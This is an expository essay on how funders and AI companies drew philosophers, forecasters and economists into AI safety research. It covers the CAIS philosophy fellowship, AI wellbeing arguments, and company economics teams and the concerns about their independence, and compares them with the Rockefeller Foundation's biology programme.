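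The results do not support the stronger claim that prizes and forecasting win people over to the field's conclusions. The superforecasters spent four months reading the case for AI risk from people the organisers paid to be persuasive, and still thought extinction very unlikely. Open Philanthropy's judges mostly rewarded essays that disagreed with them. If the purpose was to manufacture agreement, both exercises failed badly, and the funder publicised the results.

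The weaker version holds up better, because even the sceptics adopted the field's questions. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% has accepted that it can sensibly be given a probability, and others can then use that number. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for the danger of biological catastrophes, though it acknowledges that they may be wrong and that superforecasters and experts disagree substantially. One reader of the tournament's announcement had often seen people cite the median AI expert's estimate as a reason to take the risk seriously, and wondered whether experts would have given a far lower figure if asked for odds.

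## Philosophers at the Center for AI Safety who took up questions of their own

To win Open Philanthropy's essay contest, entrants had to answer the questions it set. The philosophers who joined the Center for AI Safety in January 2023 had more freedom to choose their topics, because the centre offered them a grant before they wrote anything. Most still chose problems that AI safety researchers already cared about. But two, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, asked whether people could harm an AI system, and Kirk-Giannini later argued that many researchers defined AI safety too narrowly.

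### What the centre asked for

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher from Berkeley, founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does technical research and tries to bring more people into the field. According to the centre's *About Us*, AI safety's concepts were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", and philosophers were well suited to clarifying them. The centre counted Nick Bostrom among the philosophers who had already helped to develop the field.

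In *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) offered PhD students and postdoctoral researchers $60,000 each, plus student fees and help with housing, to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. They posted the offer in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy gave $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a technical workshop and some competition prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) dates the award to February 2023, five months after the advertisement. The idea for the fellowship therefore probably came from the centre, though it may have discussed the idea with its funder earlier.

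The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* gives three examples of suitable questions: how to build systems that behave ethically in a rapidly changing world, what processes might shape the behaviour of advanced AI, and whether and how such AI could pose an existential risk. None of them is about what people might do to AI, and all are much broader than the question Open Philanthropy put to economists, which specified a growth rate and a deadline.

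One reader of *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* pointed the organisers to an existing list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, which includes puzzles such as how two AI systems that want to merge should combine their preferences. The organisers promised to look at it. They also said the fellowship was full-time. Fellows could continue their own research if it was "aligned with the sort of work we're excited to see", but would have to do anything unrelated in their free time. This rule, like the choice of fellows, let the centre select for shared interests.

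The centre's news page for the fellowship lists ten philosophers. Some were more senior than the advertisement suggested. Goldstein was an associate professor at Australian Catholic University, and Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark. Robert Long had just finished his doctorate at New York University. He already had experience in the field, because he had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute while studying for it.

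### What the fellows wrote

The centre credits the fellows with eighteen papers. Its news page gives the titles of thirteen, and eleven of those deal with subjects that the centre itself names:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making AI behave ethically | *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (William D'Alessandro); *Absolutist AI* (Mitchell Barrington) |
| Corrigibility, or getting AI to accept correction and shutdown | *The Shutdown Problem* (Elliott Thornley); *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* and *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (Goldstein) |
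| Whether and how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | *There are No Coherence Theorems* (Thornley); *Instrumental Convergence?* (J. Dmitri Gallow); *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini); *AI Deception* (Peter Park, Goldstein and others) |
| Multipolar scenarios, with several powerful AI systems | *The Polarity Problem* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) |
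| Interpretability | *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Jacqueline Harding) |

The match is slightly weaker evidence than it appears that the centre's agenda came first. The centre mentions corrigibility, multipolar scenarios and interpretability only when describing the fellows' work, so it may have learned from them that it wanted papers on those subjects. Still, none of the three was new to AI safety. Gallow's title refers to Bostrom's 2014 argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources.

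Some fellows gave unwelcome answers to these familiar questions. Thornley denied that any "coherence theorems" exist, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that a new kind of AI would make catastrophe less likely. The centre publicised both papers.

Two of the thirteen papers fit none of the centre's headings. In one, Harding, D'Alessandro, Long and Nicholas Laskowski argued that language models cannot replace human volunteers in research. Nathaniel Sharadin wrote the other, *Predicting and Preferring*.

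Other philosophers took up some of this work. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, cites Barrington and D'Alessandro on the question of which moral theory, if any, AI should follow. The institute was already connected to the fellowship, since its former director had been a guest speaker there. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks also edited an issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which gave philosophers outside the fellowship a respectable place to publish on the subject.

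### Can things go well or badly for an AI?

*AI Wellbeing*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, was the paper furthest from what the advertisement described. They argue that some existing AI systems may have lives that go better or worse for them. They focus on language agents, which combine a language model with files that store the system's observations, goals and plans.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers filled with such agents in 2023. Each agent begins with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the agent observes, and the language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do and changed its plans accordingly.

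Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first ask whether this agent wants to hold a party. On one popular theory, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. The agent passes that test. It also passes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, which is whether treating a system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Dennett's followers can deny that a thermometer passes too, because physics already explains thermometers better than psychology does. The agent might fail on theories that require conscious experience. If wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it, an agent without feelings can't want anything.

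Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then combine these theories with theories of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. Others hold that it goes well if the person's desires are satisfied, and still others that it goes well if it contains certain goods, such as knowledge and achievement, whatever the person feels about them. If satisfied desires are what matter and the agent really wants a party, a successful party is good for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this can be true even if the agent is not conscious.

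They do not claim to have proved it, and their argument relies partly on uncertainty. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that satisfying desires is enough for wellbeing, a 50% chance that, if so, language agents have desires, and a 20% chance that, if both are true, neither requires consciousness. The chance that language agents have wellbeing for this reason would then be 5%. That is low, but a company could run millions of such agents.

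Critics have attacked each part of the argument. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that none of the three theories, in its leading versions, implies that current AI has wellbeing. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit defends consciousness as a requirement and thinks that dropping it leads to even stranger conclusions. The consciousness objection seems more serious. Philosophers developed their theories of wellbeing by thinking about people and animals, in whom wanting and feeling usually go together, so they may have taken feeling for granted in theories that mention only wanting.

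### Who had asked before

The Center for AI Safety had not asked for a paper on AI wellbeing, and it could not have asked about the agents in Smallville in September 2022 because they did not yet exist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote an opinion piece for ABC News on the ethics of creating such agents in April 2023 and published the case for AI wellbeing on a philosophy blog that July. The centre did not object to the topic. Its profile *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists AI wellbeing first among his subjects during the fellowship. The centre had also taken on Long, who had led a research group on digital minds in Oxford and, according to the centre's page *Robert Long*, was working on possible AI sentience.

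Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that philosophers had paid the question little attention. That is fair for language agents, which were then a few months old, but less so for the more general idea that something could matter morally without being conscious. They applied this idea, a minority position in moral philosophy, to language agents. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* cites their paper for the idea alongside works from 2014, 2019 and 2022. One of the 2019 works is by Shelly Kagan of Yale, another of the fellowship's guest speakers.

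Long and Patrick Butlin of Oxford led a report with 17 co-authors that drew up indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems for them (Simon and Long, 2023, *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*). The public had raised the question of AI consciousness before any of the fellows reported on it, since many people had heard of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had claimed that a chatbot was sentient.

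### A broader definition of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini challenged the field more directly in a 2025 paper on the meaning of "AI safety." They defended the simple definition that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety. Under that definition, work on biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as work on AI systems that escape human control.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that many researchers accept something like this definition when asked but use a narrower one in practice. Some restrict AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems, and others treat it as a branch of engineering, which would exclude most philosophy. One example they give of the focus on catastrophe is a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that defines safety research "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Kirk-Giannini was therefore criticising Hendrycks, who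 had founded the centre that hosted him and had edited a journal issue with him.

They judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's main projects have in common and whether using it would reduce harm. The catastrophic definition does badly on the first test because most technical safety research studies existing models and applies to harms of any size. For example, the same cause, text in the training data, leads a language model to write both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb. For the second test, they imagine two papers that report similar experiments on a current model. Under the catastrophic definition, only the paper that describes its results as a lesson about future systems counts as safety research, though the other may be just as useful.

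This is a good argument against judging research by its introduction, but it is weaker against a funder like Open Philanthropy, which would reply that it compared the possible harms and found catastrophes the most important. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work on catastrophes should come first if it would do more to reduce harm. They suspect it would not, but a suspicion is unlikely to persuade a grantmaker who has spent years reaching the opposite view.

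They argue that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that conferences should accept both kinds of work, and that funders should consider projects that never mention catastrophe. They acknowledge that others had already proposed broadening the field. They had proposed it themselves in the Boston Globe in July 2023, during the fellowship, under a headline about their worries over both AI's present and its future.

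### Money for AI welfare

Donors and companies now pay for research on AI welfare, and Long, rather than *AI Wellbeing*, is the best-documented link between the fellowship and that funding. Shortly after the fellowship, he applied for $12,000 on Manifund, a website where donors support small projects, to pay for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. In his proposal, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, he cited the fellowship, his earlier work in Oxford and the new report on consciousness. The largest donor, Joel Becker, gave $7,200, or 120 hours at $60 an hour. Becker had shared a house with Long in early 2023 and had been urging him to do experiments ever since. Becker was less enthusiastic about a paper Long was writing with the philosopher Jeff Sebo, because it would involve no experiments.

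The grant helped Long finish a paper on whether AI systems' reports about themselves could reveal their moral status. According to Manifund's *Robert Long*, this work grew into a small research programme on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. 80,000 Hours notes that Long later founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare. In *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement, Eleos AI Research offers $201,634 to $428,982 a year and asks for a doctorate in computer science or the cognitive sciences.

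Larger donors also want technical people. Longview Philanthropy and two partners set up a consortium to fund work on digital sentience. Longview's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* invites computer scientists and neuroscientists to apply for research fellowships, and says it may add some for legal scholars and applied social scientists. To show that interest is growing, the announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, notes that Anthropic devoted 22 of the 123 pages of Claude 4's model card to whether the model might matter morally. It also cites scientists who think AI sentience could come soon.

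According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ researchers on AI consciousness. No published source connects those jobs to the fellowship, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini influenced the literature. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on what AI companies should do about the possibility of AI welfare, cites them. A machine learning paper also called *AI Wellbeing*, presented at a 2026 conference, measures whether language models behave as though some experiences were good or bad for them. It found that insults lowered this "functional wellbeing" and kindness raised it. Still, research on consciousness, better AI models and the companies' own interest more plausibly explain the funding than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that wellbeing does not require consciousness.

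### Why these recruits had more freedom

On the first two tests, the wellbeing paper is the clearest case so far of recruits bringing a question with them. The centre had not published the question, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worded it themselves. Most of the other fellows' papers took up questions already on the agenda.

The results of the third test are mixed. Long was studying AI sentience before the fellowship and would almost certainly have continued. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini may not have turned to AI in 2023 without the money, but they stayed with the subject afterwards. In November 2023 Kirk-Giannini gave a talk at the *AI Agency and Wellbeing Workshop* (2023) on whether language agents might be conscious. The argument in the wellbeing paper was meant not to depend on the answer to that question.

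The centre made it easier for fellows to pursue their own questions by paying for their time and giving them broad examples instead of a hypothesis. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had university posts, so they did not need the centre to renew their grants. Their careers also depended on publishing in philosophy journals, where originality counts for more than usefulness. Philosophers can change topic without new equipment, whereas Long's experiments depended on access to AI companies' models.

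On the fourth test, there is little sign that the fellows changed what the centre or Open Philanthropy paid for. The organisers had hoped to repeat the fellowship the following year if it went well. In summer 2026 the Center for AI Safety ran a three-month programme aimed at economists, lawyers and specialists in international relations, and promised scholars "institutional space to pivot research agendas toward AI". A listing on the Effective Altruism website describes a $25,000 stipend for independent research on the effects of advanced AI on society.

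## Economists and legal scholars hired by AI companies

AI companies can offer researchers private records of how people use AI and models that nobody outside the company has seen, neither of which the Center for AI Safety or Open Philanthropy could offer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used these to attract economists, and a few people who work on law, to study how AI will change society. The companies also help decide how much of that research to publish.

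Technology companies were hiring economists long before they worried about AI risk. *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies* (Athey and Luca, 2019) found that hundreds of economists with PhDs had joined them in about five years. These economists worked on problems such as pricing, strategy and the design of online platforms, whereas OpenAI wanted economists for a different purpose.

### OpenAI's 2022 call

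In March 2022, three years after asking social scientists to test debate, OpenAI invited outside researchers to study how its models might affect the economy. It wanted to start with Codex, a version of GPT-3 that could write computer code. Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, listed six subjects to study: productivity, employment, skills, competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality. They suggested, for example, that a firm could give Codex to randomly chosen teams and compare their output and hiring with those of other teams.

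Manning and colleagues presented this as AI safety research. They argued that Codex was too weak to disrupt the economy but that later models might not be, and that sudden job losses can damage people's health and lead to unrest. They traced the question to a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, who asked how to "predict and respond to the economic and social consequences" of the technology. That paper came before the economics teams at OpenAI and at Anthropic, the company Amodei now runs.

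The topic was in print before the companies recruited anyone to study it, so it passes the first test for the agenda-first account. The wording is harder to attribute to either OpenAI or outside researchers. Three of the five people who wrote the 2022 agenda worked outside OpenAI, and the agenda cites two papers Anton Korinek co-wrote, including an early version of his survey with Philip Trammell.

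OpenAI (2022) offered applicants contact with other researchers, free use of its models and invitations to help look for the models' faults, but did not promise a salary or a cash grant. In return, it wanted research that could influence how it designed and released models, as well as what governments did. The web page is dated 3 March 2022 but mentions ChatGPT, which came out that November, so OpenAI must have revised it. Its date can therefore mislead anyone trying to establish who asked a question first. The agenda is a separate document about Codex, and its date is easier to trust.

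### A chief economist and two departures

OpenAI named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji of Duke University its first chief economist in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). He had studied innovation and entrepreneurship, and had coordinated the White House's $52 billion semiconductor programme. OpenAI asked him to study growth, jobs, the effects of building AI infrastructure, and ways to help workers benefit from AI. It also expected the work to help businesses grow. Most of his brief concerned how to benefit from AI, whereas Manning and colleagues had written mainly about what might go wrong.

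Fortune (2024) reported that, at about the same time, OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which had included the economic researchers, and moving its staff to other teams. The reorganisation separated the economists from colleagues whose job was to prepare for very powerful AI.

Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises a WIRED report, he had become frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. He told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also recently left. The account relies on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot compare the published work with whatever OpenAI held back. Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit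 that tests AI models, and later co-wrote the 2026 paper on feedback loops in AI development.

OpenAI's economists have since described their job in *The “How” and “Why”*. They say they aim to measure and inform without overclaiming, and concede that a small team inside an AI company cannot be "the sole source of truth". The topics they list are not limited to good news, and include layoffs, the distribution of economic power, and AI systems that improve themselves. But Cunningham reportedly complained about publication, which a list of topics does not address. The economists also begin by stating their strong belief that AI is transformational, which many economists would treat as a question to investigate.

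### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic launched two economic projects in 2025. The Economic Index reports regularly on how people use AI tools, particularly the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic's *Economics* presents it as reliable data for workers, employers and governments. The Economic Futures Program gave small research grants, sought partnerships with independent institutes, and planned symposia at Georgetown University and the London School of Economics.

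In March 2026 Anthropic published a report from the Index which concluded that people get better at using Claude with experience. In an article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, The Economist called the finding obvious and the Index "a random collection of data" about one company's product.

The finding may be obvious, but it is hard to establish from usage records alone. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot. Half of them succeed at 80% of their tasks and the other half at 40%, for an average of 60%. If half of the less successful group then quit, the remaining users' average rises to 67%, although nobody has learned anything. Researchers can deal with this by following the same people over time, or by comparing users who are similar in other ways.

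No such adjustment would show them what happens to someone's job. Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 agenda and led its economics team for a time before leaving in May 2026, had pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that at a summit in India in February 2026, she had to explain to policymakers that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT gave only part of the picture. An outsourced worker may never have used the AI agent that replaces her, so her chats would not show that she lost her job.

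### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic combined its economists with two other teams on 11 March 2026 to form the Anthropic Institute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). One of those teams tests the limits of what AI systems can do, and the other studies how people use them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put its total staff at about 30.

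In its launch statement, Anthropic raised the broad question of how powerful AI would reshape jobs and economies. It also raised questions about new threats, the "values" that AI systems express, and who should be told if AI began to improve itself. The company announced that it had recruited Korinek, Zoë Hitzig and Matt Botvinick.

Anthropic (2026) published a much longer list of questions on 7 May. The institute asks how anyone will gain the experience to become a senior lawyer or analyst if AI does the work of paralegals and junior analysts. It also asks whether AI companies and governments could adjust how fast AI spreads through each industry, as central banks adjust interest rates to restrain inflation. Another question is whether naval law's rules for abandoned ships could apply to AI agents that run without human oversight. The institute also wants to know how governments and company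 boards could hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better versions of themselves.

Anthropic drew up the list with staff from across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission. Anthropic has since announced that the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The company had named Korinek as a recruit two months before the list came out, so he may have suggested some of the economic questions. The comparison with central banks sounds like an economist's. Anthropic's leaders had chosen jobs as a subject well before he arrived, but the newcomers may have contributed particular questions about it.

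### Recruits who had already started

Most of the economists were working on AI before the companies hired them.

| Recruit | Post | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie Chatterji (Duke) | Chief economist, OpenAI, 2024 | Innovation and entrepreneurship |
| Anton Korinek (Virginia) | Economic research, Anthropic Institute, 2026 | Growth and wages under transformative AI |
| Zoë Hitzig | Linking economics to model training, Anthropic Institute, 2026 | AI's social and economic effects, at OpenAI |
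| Matt Botvinick (Yale Law School) | AI and the rule of law, Anthropic Institute, 2026 | Neural computation at Princeton, then research at Google DeepMind |
| Alex Imas (Chicago) | Director of AGI economics, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Economic effects of advanced AI |
| Charles Jones (Stanford) | Anthropic Institute, 2026 | Growth theory, including AI's limits and dangers |

Jones co-wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, confirms in *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* that he has taken leave to join Anthropic. He, Korinek and Imas would probably have continued to study AI at their universities, so on the third test they look like newcomers with an interest of their own. Chatterji's case is more doubtful, because he had spent his career on innovation and the job may well have led him to AI.

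Google DeepMind chose its questions before it hired Imas. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) reported in January that the company wanted a chief AGI economist and considered the economy among the "most critical and least understood" subjects in a world with AGI. A March advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Director AGI Economics* (2026), sought someone to study the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources. Imas also publishes a tracker of AI's effects on productivity. According to The Economist, he finds encouraging evidence of small-scale gains but little sign of large effects on the whole economy. The questions in the advertisement are about a world that AI has already transformed, far beyond what his tracker can measure.

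AI companies have hired fewer legal scholars than economists, and the legal hires are less typical of their profession. Botvinick came to Anthropic from a fellowship at Yale Law School, but he had spent most of his career in neuroscience and AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, is to join Anthropic as chief global affairs officer, an executive post. A company can get legal advice from ordinary lawyers on its staff or at an outside firm, and may have less use for a scholar who studies what the law should be.

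The release of ChatGPT is a weaker explanation for the economists than for many other recruits. The Economist compared economists' response to AI with their response to covid-19. Two months into the pandemic, nearly a third of new papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dealt with it in some way. AI drew far less attention, and even in 2024 the NBER published more papers on covid than on AI. The Economist suggested that there was little economic data on AI to analyse, and that economists tend to doubt that any technology will change the economy quickly. By its rough count, a few dozen economists had taken jobs at the big AI companies. If public excitement had been enough to draw economists to AI, more economists at universities should have studied it.

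These few dozen are also not a fair sample of the profession. Tiku notes that Imas, Jones and Korinek had all published research on the potential benefits of highly advanced AI. In a survey cited by The Economist, the median academic economist expected American growth of 3.5% in 2050 even if AI matched or surpassed the cleverest people by 2030, while AI researchers expected 5.3%. One ranking of economists who work on AI puts Daron Acemoglu, the sceptic at MIT, first and Korinek second. Anthropic hired Korinek, who takes transformative AI more seriously. That was reasonable for a company that wants to prepare for such AI, but it still selected for shared views. The company did not select only for enthusiasm, since Jones is known partly for explaining why AI might not speed up growth very much.

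### What a company can offer, and what it can withhold

Pay is one attraction. The Economist reports that fairly junior economists can earn $300,000 a year or more at an AI company. Senior researchers can receive up to $925,000, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026). Many recruits can also keep their university posts. Chatterji, Imas, Jones and Korinek, for example, are on leave from theirs.

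Anthropic argues that good research on AI's social effects, like safety research, requires close contact with the newest systems. Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, agree that insiders know more, but see this as a reason to stay out. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier 2026) describes how company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can try. Chandar and Frazier fear that as more professors leave for what they call the "Silicon Tower", society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

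Academics can now get some of this access without taking a job. In June 2026 OpenAI invited proposals for its Economic Research Exchange (OpenAI, 2026), and by August it had chosen the first group of researchers (OpenAI, 2026). Each project receives $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, which comes to $70,000 over six months. The researchers can analyse approved data on how people use OpenAI's products, but not the conversations themselves. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path".

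OpenAI promises the researchers independence in designing and analysing their studies. It says its review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary conditions for using private data, but "appropriate context" is vaguer and might cover anything from correcting a misleading chart to asking for a more positive introduction. The call sets no time limit for the review and does not say who would settle a dispute, though the contracts may. A foundation that disliked a finding could refuse to renew the grant, as Open Philanthropy could have done with RAND, but the researchers would still have their data. An AI company can stop the next study by withdrawing access to its records, and no rival has the same ones.

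### The charge of capture

Critics worry that researchers who depend on a company will come to ask the questions it prefers and avoid conclusions it dislikes, usually without anyone ordering them to. Brad Carson, a former university president, compared AI companies to an oil company. "If you go to work for Exxon", he told Tiku, it won't let you write whatever you want about climate change. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. Carson is not an obvious enemy of the industry, since he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies.

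AI companies may also influence researchers who never take their money. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who recently moved from MIT, said that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day, and that this possibility alone can narrow what researchers study and recommend. He has publicly sworn never to work for a big technology company. His evidence is his impression of people on one floor, but a small study could test the claim by comparing what researchers publish in the years before they apply for such jobs with what similar colleagues who do not apply publish.

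Data can also influence the choice of topic. The Al Bayan column *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟* ("Are economists falling into the 'money and data' trap?") cites a study of European papers that used data from online platforms. These papers focused disproportionately on consumers and paid less attention to matters such as workers' rights. This imbalance can arise without censorship, because a platform has detailed records of what its customers buy but may have very little on how a warehouse treats its staff, or may prefer not to share it.

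Selective publication can mislead the public even if every study is honest. Suppose a company's economists complete 20 sound studies, ten with reassuring results and ten with worrying ones. If the company publishes nine of the reassuring studies and five of the worrying ones, 64% of the published studies will be reassuring. Journal referees would not catch this, because each paper is sound on its own.

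The column also reports several replies. Economists have reputations to protect, and those on leave can return to their universities. One researcher thought that grants from companies such as OpenAI were too small to tempt a leading academic to change or hide a result. That argument is convincing for $25,000, but less so for a salary of $300,000. AI companies have also shared more data than earlier technology companies, and Amodei has never promised that AI will inevitably bring prosperity.

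Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, gave the most specific reply. He said that his team commits to a method in advance and that this prevents it from hiding bad results. Committing to a method stops researchers from trying different analyses until they get an answer they like. To prevent hidden results, the company must also commit to publishing whatever the method finds. A regular series such as the Economic Index helps, because readers would notice if an edition or a familiar chart were missing. They would not notice if an unannounced one-off study went unpublished.

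### Findings the employers might not have wanted

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that junior jobs made up a smaller share of the technical positions the company was hiring for. By August, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. Staff could not keep up with everything the agents wrote. Even outside the technical teams, reading all of it would have taken half the working week.

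Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This method avoids comparing enthusiasts with everyone else, but other changes at the fast-growing company over the same months could also have raised output. The finding may not apply to other employers, since few have reorganised their work around AI as thoroughly as an AI company. The decline in junior hiring is only a decline in share, so the company may still have hired more junior staff than before.

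This finding is bad news for young programmers and may cause Anthropic trouble with politicians. But the study also reports that people who use Claude get more done, which would make it an excellent advertisement. Warnings about unemployment also suit the way Anthropic presents itself. In July the company had launched a campaign that "invites hard questions", including a commercial that opens with a burning house and has someone ask what happens if AI takes almost all the jobs. Any AI company would find it harder to publish a finding that its agents made little difference to a typical office, and such a finding would be better evidence that its economists are independent.

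OpenAI's economists also estimated that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. They considered both whether AI can do the work and how demand would change if the work became cheaper. If AI makes software much cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that software companies need more engineers. Cheaper management would not have the same effect on demand for chief executives, because each company needs only one. Chatterji wrote in his introduction that exposure to AI alone was "too blunt a measure" of disruption, and Morningstar treated the study as evidence that fears of a jobs apocalypse are exaggerated. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run change. That advice is sensible, but it also suits a company that wants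 to be taken seriously without causing alarm.

### Did the research change what the companies did?

Anthropic has made an unusually direct promise that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", and gives two examples. The first is releasing data that it would otherwise have kept private, such as the Economic Index. The second is changing how it releases technology, based on analyses of cyber threats that feed into a security initiative called Project Glasswing. The second change is more substantial, but it came from research on cyberattacks, while the example involving economists is a decision to publish their own data.

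The most likely example of feedback from the economists is a $200 million fund that Anthropic described in July 2026. It is about 30 times the size of what the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) invites universities and other institutions to run large experiments on helping people through economic disruption. It suggests pilots of guaranteed jobs, long-term basic incomes, and apprenticeships for professions whose junior tasks AI has taken over. The fund would also pay for research into who would bear the cost of taxes on AI, some of which Anthropic would presumably have to pay.

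The company says it made some of the changes because it had found it hard to manage many small grants under the 2025 programme. The new fund will not directly pay for anything below $1 million, and the company prefers projects of $5 million to $30 million. At those sizes, the fund could support between seven and 40 projects. Young economists with awkward ideas and no large institution behind them will have to seek funding elsewhere.

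Economists probably had more influence on the fund's content. Most of its topics come from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June, and the company describes the evidence on retraining as mixed. It has also published a review of that evidence by Maxim Massenkoff, one of its economists, and David Roodman, who had earlier fitted Open Philanthropy's curve of long-run growth. But Anthropic has not said who first proposed the fund, and its leaders had their own reasons to want one in a year when many voters and members of Congress were worried about jobs.

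Paying outsiders to study unemployment also does not require a company to change its product. In 2022, Manning and colleagues wanted economic evidence to help decide "if, when, and how" OpenAI released a new system. OpenAI's 2026 call has a longer list of questions, with new ones on household welfare, education and how to measure the value of AI. It mentions "internal learning" but not AI safety or decisions about releasing models. The published accounts of the two companies' economic research do not describe either company delaying or redesigning a model because of an economist's findings. At Anthropic, such a change would most likely come through Hitzig, whose job is to connect the economists' work to the training of new models.

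## What happened when funders moved researchers in other sciences

Most of the efforts to recruit economists, lawyers and philosophers to AI risk are less than ten years old, so it is too early to know how long their effects will last. Similar efforts in other sciences are older. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying physicists and chemists to work on biology. Historians have since used the foundation's archives to argue about whether it created molecular biology or helped a field that was already forming.

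### Warren Weaver's programme

Before the Second World War, private foundations were the most important patrons of university science in the United States. In the 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies tried not to tell scientists what to study, and gave money to whole institutions, mainly for buildings and endowments. *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976) reports that one Rockefeller board spent $12.2 million on the natural sciences in American universities and set aside only 1.1% of it for research. But the universities soon outgrew the foundation's resources, and it could remain influential only by concentrating on fewer subjects. After a reorganisation in 1928, its officers began to select research problems and support individual scientists who worked on them.

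The choice of biology depended heavily on who ran the foundation's natural sciences division. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who ran it briefly, had favoured research useful to agriculture and forestry. When he resigned in 1931, the foundation's president, the mathematical physicist Max Mason, replaced him with Warren Weaver, a mathematician and former colleague. Weaver believed that the future of physics lay in applying it to biology, which Kohler says was what Mason and the trustees wanted to hear.

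Weaver at first proposed to support a wide range of sciences, including the study of the earth and atmosphere. Mason cut nearly everything except the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes". Weaver and his staff then looked for researchers whose work already crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological questions, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. They supported Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds, for example, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes control metabolism. Weaver named the field "molecular biology" in 1938. By the 1950s government and industry were funding it on a larger scale, and he moved the foundation's money to agriculture.

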